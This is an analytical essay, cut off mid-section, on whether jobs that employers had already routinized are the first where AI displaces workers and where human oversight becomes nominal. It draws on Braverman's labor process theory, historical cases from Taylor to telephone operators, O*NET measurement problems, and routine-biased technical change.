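# Does the routinization of work predict where AI replaces people and weakens human oversight first?

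## The two claims and what would count as a test

Routinization means reorganizing a job so that set procedures replace most of the worker's judgment. Factory owners did this to manual work early in the twentieth century, office managers did it to clerical work, and more recently call centers and warehouses have done it with scripts, scanners and timers. Most of these workplaces adopted the procedures long before any machine could hold a conversation or read a contract. AI systems can now do both, which raises the question of whether they will take over first in jobs that employers had already reduced to set procedures.

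*Fewer routine jobs but more routine work*, an article from Eurofound, the European Union's agency for research on working conditions, gives the historical version of the argument. It argues that earlier rounds of automation came after managers had already made the work routine, through Taylorism (splitting work into prescribed and timed motions) in manufacturing and bureaucratic management in offices. Eurofound speculates that if newer technologies and management methods are now making more kinds of work routine, they may be preparing the next round. It also warns that jobs combine many kinds of task, so any one kind is a poor guide to what happens to the whole occupation. The combination also changes over time, which makes today's task list an unreliable basis for a forecast.

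### Displacement and oversight

Two claims are often made together. The first, the displacement claim, is that AI replaces people first in jobs that employers had routinized before AI arrived. Displacement means that fewer people are employed or hired for some work because a machine does it. A duller job or a smaller raise does not count as displacement, though either may be bad for the worker.

The oversight claim is that human oversight becomes nominal first in these same jobs. Oversight is effective when the person responsible has the information, competence, time and authority to change the outcome. It is nominal when an approval step exists on paper but rarely changes anything. The reasoning is that someone who has spent years without permission to depart from a script is unlikely to start overruling a machine. The claim also bears on gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence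 over institutions as AI replaces them step by step, without a sudden takeover.

Either claim could be true without the other. In *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) imagine AI agents that close a company's monthly books at 80% of a human bookkeeper's quality, while one human reviewer catches the remaining errors across fifty agents. They argue that the employer would then abolish the bookkeeper's role and keep a small team for exceptions. This is clearly displacement, but the reviewer may or may not have real control. If each agent keeps one set of books, a reviewer who works 160 hours a month has a little over three hours per set, which may be enough for a corner shop but far too little for a hospital. Oversight could also disappear without any job losses, for example if an insurer kept all its claims handlers but had them approve AI decisions too fast to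 read them.

Workers in routinized jobs have little discretion even before AI arrives. Discretion here means the worker's actual power to decide how to act, including to make an exception or refuse. A call-center agent who could not grant a refund in 2019 and cannot grant one now has lost no discretion to AI. Weak human control in these jobs is therefore not enough to support the oversight claim. The evidence must show either that control fell after AI came in, or that people in routinized jobs check similar AI output less effectively than people elsewhere.

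### Routine tasks and routinized jobs

Much of the confusion in this area comes from the word "routine", which economists apply to tasks. Autor and Price (2013), in *The Changing Task Composition of the US Labor Market*, define a task as a unit of work activity that produces output, whereas a skill is something the worker has. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, argued that computers substitute for workers in tasks that people can accomplish "by following explicit rules", and complement workers in problem-solving and complex communication. The theory of routine-biased technical change grew out of this argument. In this sense, whether a task is routine does not depend on who does it or how the employer runs the job around it.

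Employers create routinized jobs. A call-center agent who reads from a script while a supervisor watches the clock has a job about as routinized as office work gets. But when a customer mumbles, gets angry, leaves out the account number and describes the fault wrongly, the agent has to work out what the customer means, which older software could not do. A bookkeeper in a small firm may be in the opposite position. Double-entry accounting follows strict rules, yet the bookkeeper may decide what to do first, when to chase a late invoice, and when to tell the owner they won't book something.

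A theory about routine tasks and a theory about routinized jobs make different predictions about a bookkeeper and a call-center agent. The first predicts that software will take over the bookkeeper's ledger entries, and the second predicts that AI will replace the call-center agent.

Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI and jobs* that generative AI can learn implicit rules from large amounts of data, so cognitive tasks that used to count as non-routine "become" routine. If that usage is applied consistently, the theory is impossible to refute, because any task counts as routine once a machine learns to do it. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues themselves conclude that the split between routine and non-routine tasks is too crude for generative AI, and propose sorting tasks into simple and complex ones.

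In *A comprehensive European database of tasks indices for socio-economic research*, Bisello, Fana and colleagues (2021) separate the two meanings better than most. They classify the content of work (lifting, reading, calculating, selling) separately from its methods and tools. Autonomy and routine both fall under methods, because they depend on how people have chosen to organize production. The underlying scheme, from Fernández-Macías and Bisello's *A Taxonomy of Tasks for Assessing the Impact of New Technologies on Work* (2020), borrows from labor process theory, the study of how employers gain control over the way people work. Other researchers combine the two meanings. One German survey that Bisello and colleagues describe treats lack of autonomy as one of two dimensions of "routine", so a high score could come from simple tasks or from a strict boss.

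### Measuring routinization

Most of the statistics in this field rest on the Occupational Information Network, or O*NET, which the US Department of Labor sponsors. O*NET holds detailed data on 923 occupations, including more than 19,000 task statements and ratings of skills, abilities and working conditions. It replaced the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, whose analysts visited workplaces and watched people work. Many of O*NET's ratings come from people who hold the jobs, with occupational experts filling gaps. The National Academies date data collection under O*NET's current center to 2000. In *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O*NET System*, Putka, Voss and Lewis (2026) found that 16 of the 19 core studies of AI and work in their review used O*NET, so any weakness in O*NET affects most of this literature.

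Routinization has three parts, and they need separate measures.

Standardization means fixing in advance how to do a task and what its result must look like. Eurofound asks workers about it directly and builds its index from their reports of numerical production or performance targets and precise quality standards. O*NET measures the reverse, how much freedom the worker has to determine tasks, priorities and goals. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Work Context* has a close equivalent, the extent to which the job is "structured for the worker". Ideally we would know whether a written script exists, but none of these measures establishes that.

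Deskilling means redesigning work so that it needs less skill from the person who does it. A job that never needed much skill has not been deskilled, so detecting deskilling requires measurements at two dates. The obvious measure is the preparation an occupation requires, which O*NET summarizes in levels called Job Zones. But according to O*NET's *What's New?* (2026), the program went from five levels to four in February 2026 and updated the assignments of 325 occupations. Anyone who directly compares a 2019 level with a 2026 level will mistake some of these revisions for changes in the jobs.

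Metric-driven management means directing and judging workers mainly by recorded numbers such as handling time, output or error rate. O*NET's content model, its list of the information used to describe occupations, includes a nearly ideal question about how many of a worker's individual goals are quantitative. But that question belongs to a branch on organizational context, separate from the Work Context ratings. Work Context has an item on whether machinery sets the pace of work, but it fits assembly lines better than jobs managed by metrics. O*NET plans to add electronic performance monitoring in a future release, which will be too late to provide a baseline from before AI.

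The parts of routinization can occur separately. Airline pilots follow checklists, but flying takes skill. A sales representative on commission is measured by sales figures but may sell however they like. Eurofound's index counts numerical targets as standardization, so it could not show whether AI is adopted where work is scripted or where it has numerical targets.

A bigger problem is that occupational databases average over workers. As Bisello and colleagues note, they miss differences within occupations and between sectors, and they were not designed to track change. This is a minor problem for most purposes, but it makes the databases nearly unusable here, because routinization is something a particular employer does. A customer-service representative at a telephone company with a script and a timer gets the same O*NET score as one at a small hotel who can give refunds at will. Studies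 at this level can test whether AI displaces workers first in typically routinized occupations, which is a weaker proposition than the displacement claim. Surveys of individuals capture the differences between workers in the same occupation. The 2015 European Working Conditions Survey, for example, interviewed nearly 44,000 workers in 35 countries, but it normally runs only every five years, and Eurofound postponed the 2020 round because of the pandemic.

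### From exposure to displacement

Several steps separate an AI system being able to do some work from a person losing their job, and studies often measure one step but discuss another.

Exposure is an estimate of how much of a job's work AI could do or speed up. Eloundou and colleagues, as quoted by Putka and colleagues, define a task as exposed if access to a GPT-type system would cut the time it takes by at least half. Such measures estimate feasibility, and del Rio-Chanona and colleagues object that they leave out the economic, legal, ethical and social factors that determine whether and how fast employers adopt the technology.

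The next stage is use, when somebody works with AI on the task. Records of chatbot conversations capture some of this use. Putka and colleagues caution that chat applications are only a small part of the ways AI can enter work, so a job that looks untouched in the chat records may involve a lot of AI use that the records miss.

Delegation is handing a task to AI to carry out, as distinct from asking AI for help with it. A company delegates when it lets a chatbot answer customers, but a worker who has the chatbot polish a letter is only getting help. Putka and colleagues draw a similar line between augmentation, where people stay responsible for the decisions, and automation, where AI systems "act without human approval". This distinction can miss the weakened oversight that the oversight claim is about. If an employee clicks "approve" four hundred times a day without reading, a human has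 formally approved everything, so the arrangement could count as augmentation.

Even when AI takes over a task completely, no one necessarily loses a job. In the standard task model that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues summarize, a firm must complete every task to produce anything, just as a car needs brakes as well as a welded chassis, so the firm still needs people for the remaining tasks. Higher demand can also preserve jobs. Suppose ten people spend a fifth of their hours on a task and their employer gives all of it to AI. Eight people can now produce the same output. If the firm then lowers its price and gets 25% more orders, it needs ten people again (0.8 × 1.25 = 1).

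Gupta and Kumar reply that AI agents can run an entire workflow, coordination included, which leaves no remainder to protect the worker. It is a serious objection, but their own measure does not settle it. For each task in an occupation they multiply four numbers, then add up the results:

score = Σ (importance × AI capability × workflow coverage × adoption)

The importance weights come from O*NET. Adoption follows an S-shaped curve that they calibrate for each region. Coverage depends on keywords, so the word "negotiate" in a task statement lowers it by a quarter, while a task about consulting clients to resolve problems gets no reduction because it lacks a keyword. They acknowledge this flaw. They call the result displacement risk, but it is a projection from exposure and expected adoption, so an occupation can score high even if no one in it has lost a job.

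### What a fair test needs

The measure of routinization has to predate AI, which for generative AI means before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. After that, AI can also cause routinization, since an employer may write scripts and standardize forms in order to install an AI system. Old O*NET releases can provide this measure, and O*NET's *Work Context* file records a date and a source for each rating, so a researcher can discard any made too late. The outcome has to be measured later, and the test has to account for earlier trends, because some routinized occupations may already have been shrinking through offshoring or older software.

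Call center work is routinized, but it is also digital, based largely on language and often poorly paid. If AI replaces the workers, any of these features could be the reason. The table lists five rival predictors, each with a kind of job that would help distinguish it from routinization.

| Rival predictor | Why AI might replace people there first | A telling case |
|---|---|---|
| Digital work | Software can reach the inputs and outputs without a robot | Warehouse picking: tightly timed, but physical |
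| Language-heavy work | Language models learned from text | Freelance translation: all language, few imposed procedures |
| Verifiability (how cheaply and reliably someone can check a result) | Employers can catch bad output and trust the rest | Programming: tests check the code, but the programmer plans the work |
| Wage level | Each replaced hour saves more where pay is high | Financial analysis: high pay and wide discretion |
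| Share of beginners | Not hiring is easier than firing, and beginners lean on codified knowledge | Trainee lawyers: new to the work, in a loosely scripted profession |

Codified knowledge is knowledge that people have written down and can teach from documents. Its opposite is tacit knowledge, which a person gains by practice and cannot fully put into rules.

In statistical form, the displacement claim is about one coefficient:

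change in employment = a + b × (earlier routinization) + c × (rival predictors) + error

The claim implies that b is negative, meaning that among jobs that are equally digital, language-heavy, well paid and so on, the more routinized ones lose people sooner. If b shrinks to zero once the rival variables are included, routinization was probably only correlated with the real cause.

Some of the rival explanations are probably not independent of routinization. Code either passes its tests or fails them, however the company manages its programmers, but in a call center, management created much of the verifiability when it began to score every call. Controlling for verifiability there would remove part of the effect that the test is meant to measure. Task complexity, the explanation del Rio-Chanona and colleagues favor, raises the same problem. They judge it by knowledge requirements, clarity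 of goals, interdependence and need for context, and a good script is designed to reduce complexity on most of these measures. A careful study would therefore report its estimate both with and without such variables.

The oversight claim needs its own outcome measures: how often reviewers change a decision, how long they spend on each case, whether they catch errors that researchers have planted, and what happens to them when they say no. A low rate of changes proves little by itself, because reviewers should rarely change excellent output. Rival explanations also need not work the same way for both claims. Verifiability could speed up displacement because employers trust the machine sooner, but also preserve oversight because the remaining workers can still spot mistakes.

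## Labor process theory and the historical cases behind it

The idea that managers make work ready for machines comes mainly from Harry Braverman, a former coppersmith and steel layout man who became a socialist publisher. He began *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) by asking why experts kept writing that modern jobs needed more education and intelligence than ever, while the people in those jobs complained that the work was mindless. He argued that employers had deliberately removed skill from jobs because this made workers cheaper and easier to control. The field that grew out of his book is called labor process theory.

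### How managers take over the knowledge of the work

Braverman's argument starts from the fact that an employer who pays for a day of someone's time, unlike one who buys a ton of steel, can't be sure how much they will get. The amount of work done depends on how fast the worker goes and how much the worker knows. If only the worker understands the job, the employer can't even tell how long it should take.

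Frederick Taylor, the engineer behind Taylorism, faced a slowdown in the 1880s as a new gang boss at the Midvale Steel Works. The machinists had agreed to produce about a third of what they could. Taylor knew this because he had been one of them. He laid men off and trained laborers to run the lathes, but the laborers joined the slowdown. It took him two or three years to end it, and he had to halve the laborers' piece rate to do so. In Braverman's reading, Taylor concluded from this fight that management would stay weak as long as workers decided how to do the work.

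Taylor's remedy began with collecting what the workers knew. He counted twelve variables that a machinist at a lathe has to decide, including the cutting tool, the speed, the depth of the cut, and whether to use a coolant. He spent 26 years testing them, in 30,000 to 50,000 recorded trials that cut up more than 800,000 pounds of metal, and put the results into a slide rule that gave the best combination for each step. The slide rule codified much of the machinists' tacit knowledge, which now belonged to the company.

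The next step was to move planning from the shop floor to a planning department. Taylor wrote that "all possible brain work should be removed from the shop." Braverman calls this the separation of conception from execution. He prefers that phrase to the more common "separation of mental and manual labor" because office work can be divided the same way, with a few people designing a procedure and everyone else following it.

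The planners then sent the knowledge back to the shop floor as orders. According to Taylor, whom Mikamoto (2026) quotes in *Real Subsumption and AI*, most workers received complete written instructions, prepared at least a day ahead, on what to do, how to do it and exactly how long to take.

Taylor went further in his most famous demonstration, at Bethlehem Steel, where a man with a watch told a laborer when to pick up a 92-pound piece of iron and when to rest. The laborer went from carrying about 12½ tons a day to 47½, and his daily pay rose from $1.15 to $1.85. By Taylor's own account, only about one man in eight in that gang could have kept up. Carrying iron had never needed much skill, so standardizing it involved hardly any deskilling. The lathe is the better example of what Braverman had in mind, because there the company took over knowledge that machinists had needed years to acquire.

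### The Babbage principle

Routinized work is also cheaper. Adam Smith had explained why a pin factory with eighteen separate operations produces so many pins: workers get quicker at one operation, they lose no time switching between operations, and someone may invent a machine to help. In 1832, the English mathematician Charles Babbage added a reason Smith had missed. If one person makes the whole pin, the employer has to pay that person enough for the hardest operation all day, even during the easy ones.

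Suppose 20% of a job needs someone who earns $40 an hour, and a person at $15 can do the rest. If the expert does everything, an hour of work costs $40. If the employer divides the job, the average hour costs:

0.2 × $40 + 0.8 × $15 = $8 + $12 = $20

The cost has halved although nobody works any faster. Braverman similarly notes that, on Babbage's own figures for pins, an all-craftsman workforce would have more than doubled the labor cost, even at the same speed. He also quotes the economist John R. Commons, who found more than thirty specialties in meatpacking, at twenty rates of pay from 16 to 50 cents an hour. Only the men paid 50 cents used a knife on the most delicate parts of the hide.

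The calculation leaves out the cost of coordination. Someone has to pass the work back and forth and check it, and if that adds $5 an hour, a quarter of the saving is gone. The calculation also assumes that the employer has enough difficult work to keep the expert busy. Braverman himself says that dividing work this way is impractical when there is only a small quantity of it.

Dividing a craft into simple operations makes mechanization easier because engineers can mechanize one simple operation much more easily than a whole craft. Braverman adds that managers also mechanize to control workers. A conveyor belt, for example, sets the pace of an assembly line, which managers had been trying to do through discipline.

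But dividing the work also makes it harder to predict displacement from routinization, because the machine becomes easier to build but less worth buying. In the example above, a machine that costs $18 an hour to run would save money if it replaced a $40 expert but lose money if it replaced a $15 helper. *What is the Future of Work in the Generative AI Era?* (Liu, 2025) makes a related point about robots, that a large pool of badly paid workers weakens the incentive to adopt them. Braverman's argument explains what employers would find easy to automate, which is only part of their decision.

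### Did routinization come before the machine?

The neatest case for the theory is the enormous new set of logarithmic and trigonometric tables that the French government commissioned from the engineer Gaspard de Prony in the 1790s. De Prony had read Adam Smith's account of pin-making and decided to divide the work the same way. A handful of mathematicians chose the formulas. Seven or eight people skilled at calculation turned the formulas into starting numbers and instructions, and sixty to eighty others did the rest, using only addition and subtraction. Babbage reported in his 1832 book that nine-tenths of this last group knew no other arithmetic, and that they usually made fewer mistakes than those who knew more.

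De Prony could do this because of the method of differences. For example, the gaps between the squares 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 are 3, 5, 7 and 9, and each gap is 2 more than the one before. Adding 2 to the last gap (9 + 2 = 11) and then adding the result to the last square (25 + 11 = 36) gives the next square without any multiplication. Logarithms need more columns of differences, and a planner has to supply new starting values from time to time, but everything in between is addition.

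Babbage designed his Difference Engine to do these additions with gear wheels. In Monthly Review's *Braverman, Monopoly Capital, and AI*, the sociologist John Bellamy Foster treats such engines as a direct outgrowth of the division of labor, and in this case the division of labor did come first, as the theory requires. But Babbage never finished a full-sized engine, and people went on doing sums like these for a living, later with desk calculators, until electronic computers replaced them in the middle of the twentieth century. The routine work in de Prony's workshop predicted very well which tasks a machine would take over, but the replacement came about 150 years later.

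#### Machine tools

Metalworking fits the theory less well. Braverman cites an estimate that three-quarters of production in the American metalworking industries came in batches of fifty pieces or fewer. Specialized automatic machinery wasn't economical for such small batches, so companies relied on machinists with general-purpose tools. Managers had divided some of this work and planned the operations using Taylor's methods, but decades after Taylor they still needed skilled people at the machines.

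Numerical control changed this. The US Air Force financed the research, and in 1952 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology demonstrated a milling machine that took its instructions as coded numbers. Companies soon put such instructions on punched tape. According to Braverman, they generally replaced the machinist with three people. A programmer planned each cut from the drawing, a second worker punched the plan onto tape for little more than half a machinist's pay, and an operator tended the machine. Companies in a University of Michigan survey reported that training an operator cost about twelve times as much for conventional machines as for the new ones. Braverman took this to mean that training fell from four years to four months.

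Most of the deskilling therefore arrived with the machine, whereas the displacement claim requires it to come earlier. Braverman acknowledges that the technology did not require this deskilling. Machinists already knew how to cut metal, which was most of what a programmer needed to know, and nothing technical prevented them from writing the programs. He quotes a government journal reporting that skilled machinists often filled the programming jobs, though he expected cheaper college graduates to take over. He was also writing very early in the adoption of numerical control. In 1968, no more than 1% of the machine tools in use had it.

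The historian David Noble later wrote *Forces of Production* (1984), which centers on why managers chose numerical control over a rival method called record-playback. In record-playback, a machinist made the first part by hand while the machine recorded the movements, and the machine then repeated them to make more. This would have kept the skill on the shop floor. Noble argued that managers and the Air Force preferred numerical control partly because it moved decisions into the office. Braverman mentions that the Air Force also had a technical reason, since it wanted parts with complicated curved surfaces, which were slow and difficult to cut when the machinist had to do the calculations along the way. The two motives are hard to separate because both led to the same purchase.

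Record-playback is a problem for the theory whichever motive mattered more. It copied a craftsman's skill without anyone having to write rules for it, so the job did not need to be routinized first.

In Braverman's account of steel layout, a trade he had practiced himself, employers divided the job before the machine came, as the theory says, but the first machine replaced the part that was still skilled. A layout man read the blueprint and marked each steel plate to show where to cut, drill and bend. Shops with enough work gave the simplest part, punching rows of small marks, to "markers" who were paid far less. In the 1950s, companies began to project the drawing onto the steel from a slide. This left people only the marking, so the layout man became a marker too. Numerical control then made the layout step unnecessary.

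#### Telephone exchanges

The best evidence on what happens to workers whose jobs are automated comes from telephone operators, who connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. The work was fast and repetitive, and in the early 1920s operators made up around half the workforce of AT&T, then the largest employer in the United States. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) studies how dial telephones replaced them.

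A working mechanical telephone switch existed by the early 1890s, but AT&T's engineers did not begin to recommend it until 1917, and the company did not finish converting its network until 1978. The early equipment was no cheaper than operators and performed no better. In *Organizational Frictions and Increasing Returns to Automation* (2022), Feigenbaum and Gross add that operators' work was tied to nearly every other part of the business, which made it hard to change on its own.

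Growth eventually led telephone companies to automate switching. An exchange with 10,000 subscribers has almost 50 million possible pairs of callers, and manual switching became steadily more expensive as networks expanded. Feigenbaum and Gross found that population had nearly ten times the explanatory power of any other variable in explaining which cities went over to dial before 1940. Much still depended on local managers. Lawrence, Massachusetts, changed over in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, waited until March 1939. Operators presumably did much the same work in both places, so routinization can't explain the fourteen-year gap.

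Routinization does better at explaining which part of the telephone operator's job was automated. Dial equipment handled local calls, while human operators kept long-distance calls, information and emergencies. These operators now had to be better trained and tended to be older. This supports the economists' theory of routine tasks at least as much as Braverman's, since connecting a local call follows explicit rules however the company manages its operators.

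Feigenbaum and Gross measured the effect on jobs by comparing 2,845 cities of up to 100,000 people, 261 of which had changed over by 1940. After a changeover, the number of young women working as operators immediately fell by 50% to 80%. To find out what happened to the women who lost these jobs, they linked census records through a genealogy website, because earlier methods had lost track of most women when they married and changed their names. They then compared operators with similar working women from the same neighborhoods, in cities with and without a changeover.

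| Group | What happened after a city changed to dial |
|---|---|
| Existing operators, all ages | 8 percentage points less likely to be operators at the next census, about a third below the rate at which they would otherwise have stayed |
| Existing operators over 25 | About 7 points less likely to be working at all |
| Existing operators who still had a job | About 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation |
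| Young women in later years | No measurable fall in overall employment |

The later generation found other work, mainly as typists and secretaries or in restaurants. Most of the growth in secretarial jobs came in industries that had not employed such workers before, which Feigenbaum and Gross interpret as employers finding new uses for newly available workers. They found no clear fall in wages, though their data could not rule out a rise or fall of 10%. The adjustment went less well in manufacturing cities and in places that the Great Depression had hit hard.

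Telephone operators were displaced, and those with the most years in the job bore most of the harm. But one occupation is not enough to show that routinized jobs are automated first. Typing was also repetitive office work, and it grew while telephone operation shrank.

### Objections to Braverman

Many labor process scholars thought Braverman had asked the right question but disagreed with his answer. Michael Burawoy, a sociologist who worked as a machine operator in a Chicago-area engine plant in the 1970s, asked why his coworkers worked as hard as they did. He found that they treated the production quota as a game, which he called "making out." Beating the quota gave them some satisfaction and a bit more pay, and by playing the game they accepted its rules. If workers cooperate willingly, employers have less need to take away their skill.

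Andrew Friedman and Richard Edwards made similar arguments about managers. Friedman distinguished direct control, such as Taylorism, from responsible autonomy, in which the employer gives workers some freedom and status and relies on their loyalty. Edwards described a sequence in American firms, from personal supervision by the boss, to pacing by machines, to bureaucratic control through job grades, written rules and promotion ladders. Hornung reports in *Reconstitution of Labor Process Analysis for Algorithmic Management and Platform Work* that later research broadly supported the critics, finding that deskilling is one strategy among several and that employers may raise the skills of some workers while lowering those of others.

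Mikamoto replies that the critics confuse Taylorism's methods, such as stopwatches and close supervision, with its purpose, which was to move knowledge from workers to the company. A firm with friendly managers and a pension plan may still have done that. This seems a fair reading of Braverman, but it doesn't answer Friedman's point. Some employers do leave the knowledge and the decisions with their workers because it is profitable. This is a problem for Braverman, but it helps anyone testing the displacement claim, because firms in the same line of business differ in how far they have routinized the work.

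Braverman wrote as though capitalism were lowering skill across the whole economy. In a 1987 article on the deskilling controversy, the sociologist Paul Attewell criticized both the theory and the evidence for it, which consists largely of case studies. A historian can always find a trade that lost its skill, but showing a general decline requires also counting the trades that gained skill and new occupations such as computer programming.

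Braverman's defenders answer that he was describing polarization. Mikamoto quotes Foster making this argument, and Braverman's book supports it, describing a structure in which a few people hold most of the special knowledge while everyone else does simple work. Suppose a company replaces ten machinists with two highly trained programmers and eight operators. Average skill could have risen or fallen, depending on how one scores the programmers, but eight of the ten jobs clearly need less skill than before. Polarization is easier to defend than general deskilling, but also harder to refute, since a rise in average skill would not contradict it.

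Most of this dispute does not affect the displacement claim, which requires only that some jobs had become more routinized than others before AI arrived. The charge that Braverman was nostalgic for craft work does not affect it either, because he could have been nostalgic and still right about the order of events. According to Jacobin's *A Half-Century of Harry Braverman's Labor and Monopoly Capital* (2025), he had answered that charge in his introduction.

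Paul Thompson's complaint is more relevant. He argued that Braverman deliberately left out workers' consciousness and struggle, and so neglected how resistance affects technology and the organization of work. Mikamoto replies that Braverman knew an employer can't be sure how much work a wage will buy, and Braverman's book does spend several pages on Taylor's long fight at Midvale. But the workers who resist in the book always seem to lose. If organized workers can delay a machine or keep control of it, two equally routinized jobs may have quite different futures.

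The strongest counterexamples to the displacement claim are cases where machines replaced skilled craft directly. The Luddites, the English knitters who smashed machines in 1811, were skilled workers, and no manager had first reduced their trade to simple motions. Factories made cloth more cheaply and took their customers. Marx observed that women and children did most of the work in the English textile mills, at a fraction of the wages of the male artisans before them. Although work inside the mills was routinized, most of the people who lost their living had worked outside them.

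Braverman insists on the difference between dividing society into trades and dividing a trade into fragments, and only the second is routinization. He would therefore undermine this distinction by replying that the division of labor had come first in a broader sense, since spinning, weaving and finishing were already separate trades.

### How recent writers apply the theory to AI

Most current research in this tradition is about how employers control people who still have jobs. Hornung sorts fifty years of it into five waves, the latest of which studies algorithmic management and platform work. Hornung also lists the assumptions that labor process scholars still broadly share:

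- The workplace is the most important place to study how power works in society.
- Competition forces firms to keep reorganizing work.
- An employer who buys labor does not know in advance how much work it will yield.
- Managers therefore need some way to control workers.
- The interests of workers and employers conflict.

The list no longer includes deskilling, so a scholar could accept all five items and still expect AI to replace lawyers before call-center agents. The prediction that routinized jobs go first belongs to Braverman's version of the theory, not to the field as a whole.

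Foster still defends Braverman's version. In Monthly Review he argues that Babbage, Marx and Taylor all regarded the division of labor as the basis on which machinery developed, and he treats AI as a more advanced form of the same automation. He also recovers Braverman's point, which most summaries leave out, that a single modern machine can carry out all the steps of Smith's pin factory and so reunite the work that employers once divided. A group of workers could in principle run the machine, repair it and improve its design, with nobody stuck at one task for life. Braverman thought that employers would divide the new work again because divided labor is cheaper.

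Foster doubts that AI will displace workers on a mass scale and thinks it mostly makes work more precarious. He cites an estimate that at least 41 million Americans do some gig work, and the 100,000 temporary and contract workers Google hired to scan books. Neither figure tests his claim, because people do gig work for many reasons and scanning books created jobs.

Foster's point about reunification complicates the displacement claim more than he seems to intend. Whether an employer has already split a job into simple steps matters a great deal when a machine can do only one of them. It matters much less if Gupta and Kumar are right that AI agents can run an entire workflow, because an agent could then take over the job without anyone dividing it first.

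Mikamoto offers the most concrete recent application, to Japanese manufacturing. Nichirei Foods, the country's largest frozen food company, used to rely on experts to decide from experience where to put each worker on the production line. An AI system from Hitachi now derives the staffing plan from past plans and decisions, and Mikamoto reports that this cut planning time by a tenth. At the brewer Kirin, production planning drew on craft knowledge, and training a professional brewer usually takes a decade or more. Kirin's developers interviewed skilled workers at each factory and built what they learned into an AI planning system that managers can now use to choose ingredients and fermentation times.

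Mikamoto concludes that AI completes what Taylor began. Taylor needed managers to extract knowledge from workers who resisted. In this account, AI lets the company collect that knowledge as data during production. Workers then have less opportunity to resist and the company has less need for managers, so AI also threatens the people who plan the work.

The Kirin case does not quite support this. To build the software, the developers had to go from factory to factory asking skilled workers how they did their jobs, which is also the first step in Taylor's method. Those workers could have refused or withheld the most useful parts of what they knew. The evidence for both companies comes from a press release and news reports from 2017 and 2020, before generative AI. Mikamoto gives no figures for how many people either company employed in planning before and after the systems were introduced, so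 these cases show delegation that may lead to displacement.

The Kirin case also fits poorly with the claim that AI replaces people first in routinized work. In Braverman's theory, companies want workers' knowledge, and Kirin plainly did. But Kirin went straight to its most experienced people, without first turning brewery planning into a dull, scripted job and then automating it. In factories that Taylor's successors had already organized, the work still left to plan was skilled, so an AI planning system could be useful there.

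Liu adds examples from outside the factory, including freelance writers and translators who lost work to chatbots. Their clients had never seriously routinized the work. They bought it elsewhere, as the knitters' customers had.

### What the theory predicts, and what would refute it

Braverman's version of the theory predicts that once an employer has studied the work, divided it, and written the procedures, it is easier to install a machine. Applied to AI, the theory predicts that AI will replace people first where work has been routinized.

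The clearest test would compare employers within one occupation. For example, two insurers might handle the same kinds of claims and pay similar wages, but one has used detailed scripts and quotas since 2015, while the other lets its claims handlers decide for themselves. If Braverman is right, the first insurer should cut its claims staff earlier. Wages have to be similar because if routinization has also lowered them at the first insurer, it may have less reason to replace its staff, as with the $15 helper.

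The theory would be weakened if the two insurers cut staff at the same rate, or if AI systems usually learned from finished work, such as old contracts or recorded calls, and replaced people whose methods nobody ever wrote down. Learning this way would be record-playback on a large scale, and it would make earlier routinization unnecessary. The theory would also lose its value as a forecast if employers mostly wrote the scripts while installing the AI, as happened with much of the machinist's work under numerical control, because routinization would still accompany displacement but would not come early enough to predict it.

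The theory also makes a prediction about oversight that the historical cases do not test. A machine operator who never learned to cut metal has little basis for noticing a mistake in the tape that controls the machine. Similarly, people whose employers taught them only to follow a procedure should catch fewer errors in AI output than people who once did the whole job, even with equal time and authority to intervene. If they catch just as many, deskilling does not weaken oversight in the way Braverman's account implies.

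## Routine-biased technical change and its record with computers

Labor economists reached a similar forecast by asking what computers can do, with little reference to managers. In 2003, Autor and colleagues argued that computers replace people in tasks that follow explicit rules. They trace this ability back to the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove patterns from instructions punched on cards. Two centuries later, computers were vastly faster and cheaper, but nearly all still worked by following stored instructions.

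Autor and colleagues sorted tasks by whether anyone could write such instructions, and by whether the work deals with information or with physical things.

| | Routine tasks | Nonroutine tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Record-keeping, calculation, repetitive customer service such as a bank teller's. Computers replace people. | Medical diagnosis, legal writing, selling, managing others. Computers make people more productive. |
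| Physical | Picking, sorting, repetitive assembly. Computers replace people. | Cleaning, truck driving. Computers make little difference. |

A task can be nonroutine without being difficult. Most adults can clean a bathroom, but in 2003 nobody could program a robot to do it. A machine can also replace a person at a task without doing everything the person did. Cash machines took over much of the bank teller's work, although they can't check a signature or make small talk.

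### How cheap computers move people to other tasks

The falling price of computing drives everything else in the model. An industry's output is:

output = (routine labor + computers)^(1 − β) × (nonroutine labor)^β

The number β lies between 0 and 1 and is larger in industries that depend more on nonroutine work. The plus sign means that a computer can replace a person in routine tasks, so no employer will pay a person more for a unit of routine work than a computer would cost to do it. The multiplication means that each kind of work makes the other more valuable. For example, when records become cheap, someone who can draw conclusions from them is worth more.

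Suppose a clerk can either process ten forms an hour or settle eight complaints. If employers pay $2 per form or complaint, the clerk earns $20 an hour from forms and $16 from complaints, and so processes forms. A computer then lowers the price of processing a form to $1.50. Forms now pay $15 an hour, so the clerk switches to complaints. The industry processes more forms than before because processing is cheaper, but fewer people do it.

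In the model, this clerk is never out of work, because people can move freely to whatever job pays best. When dial equipment replaced telephone operators, the older ones had a much harder time.

The model overlaps with Braverman's theory in one place. Autor and colleagues note that machines can often do a manual task that seems to need human eyes and hands if someone controls the surroundings. They cite the economist Herbert Simon, who wrote in 1960 that controlling the environment is a substitute for flexibility. For example, a robot that can't pick a loose tomato out of a heap can move identical barcoded crates. An employer can therefore turn a nonroutine task into a routine one by standardizing its surroundings. If employers often do this, routinized jobs will tend to contain more routine tasks, and the two theories will predict some of the same job losses.

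### What happened between 1960 and 1998

To test the model, Autor and colleagues combined employment data from the census and surveys with the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, whose examiners had rated more than 12,000 occupations. They ranked the amount of each kind of task on a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 was the 1960 average.

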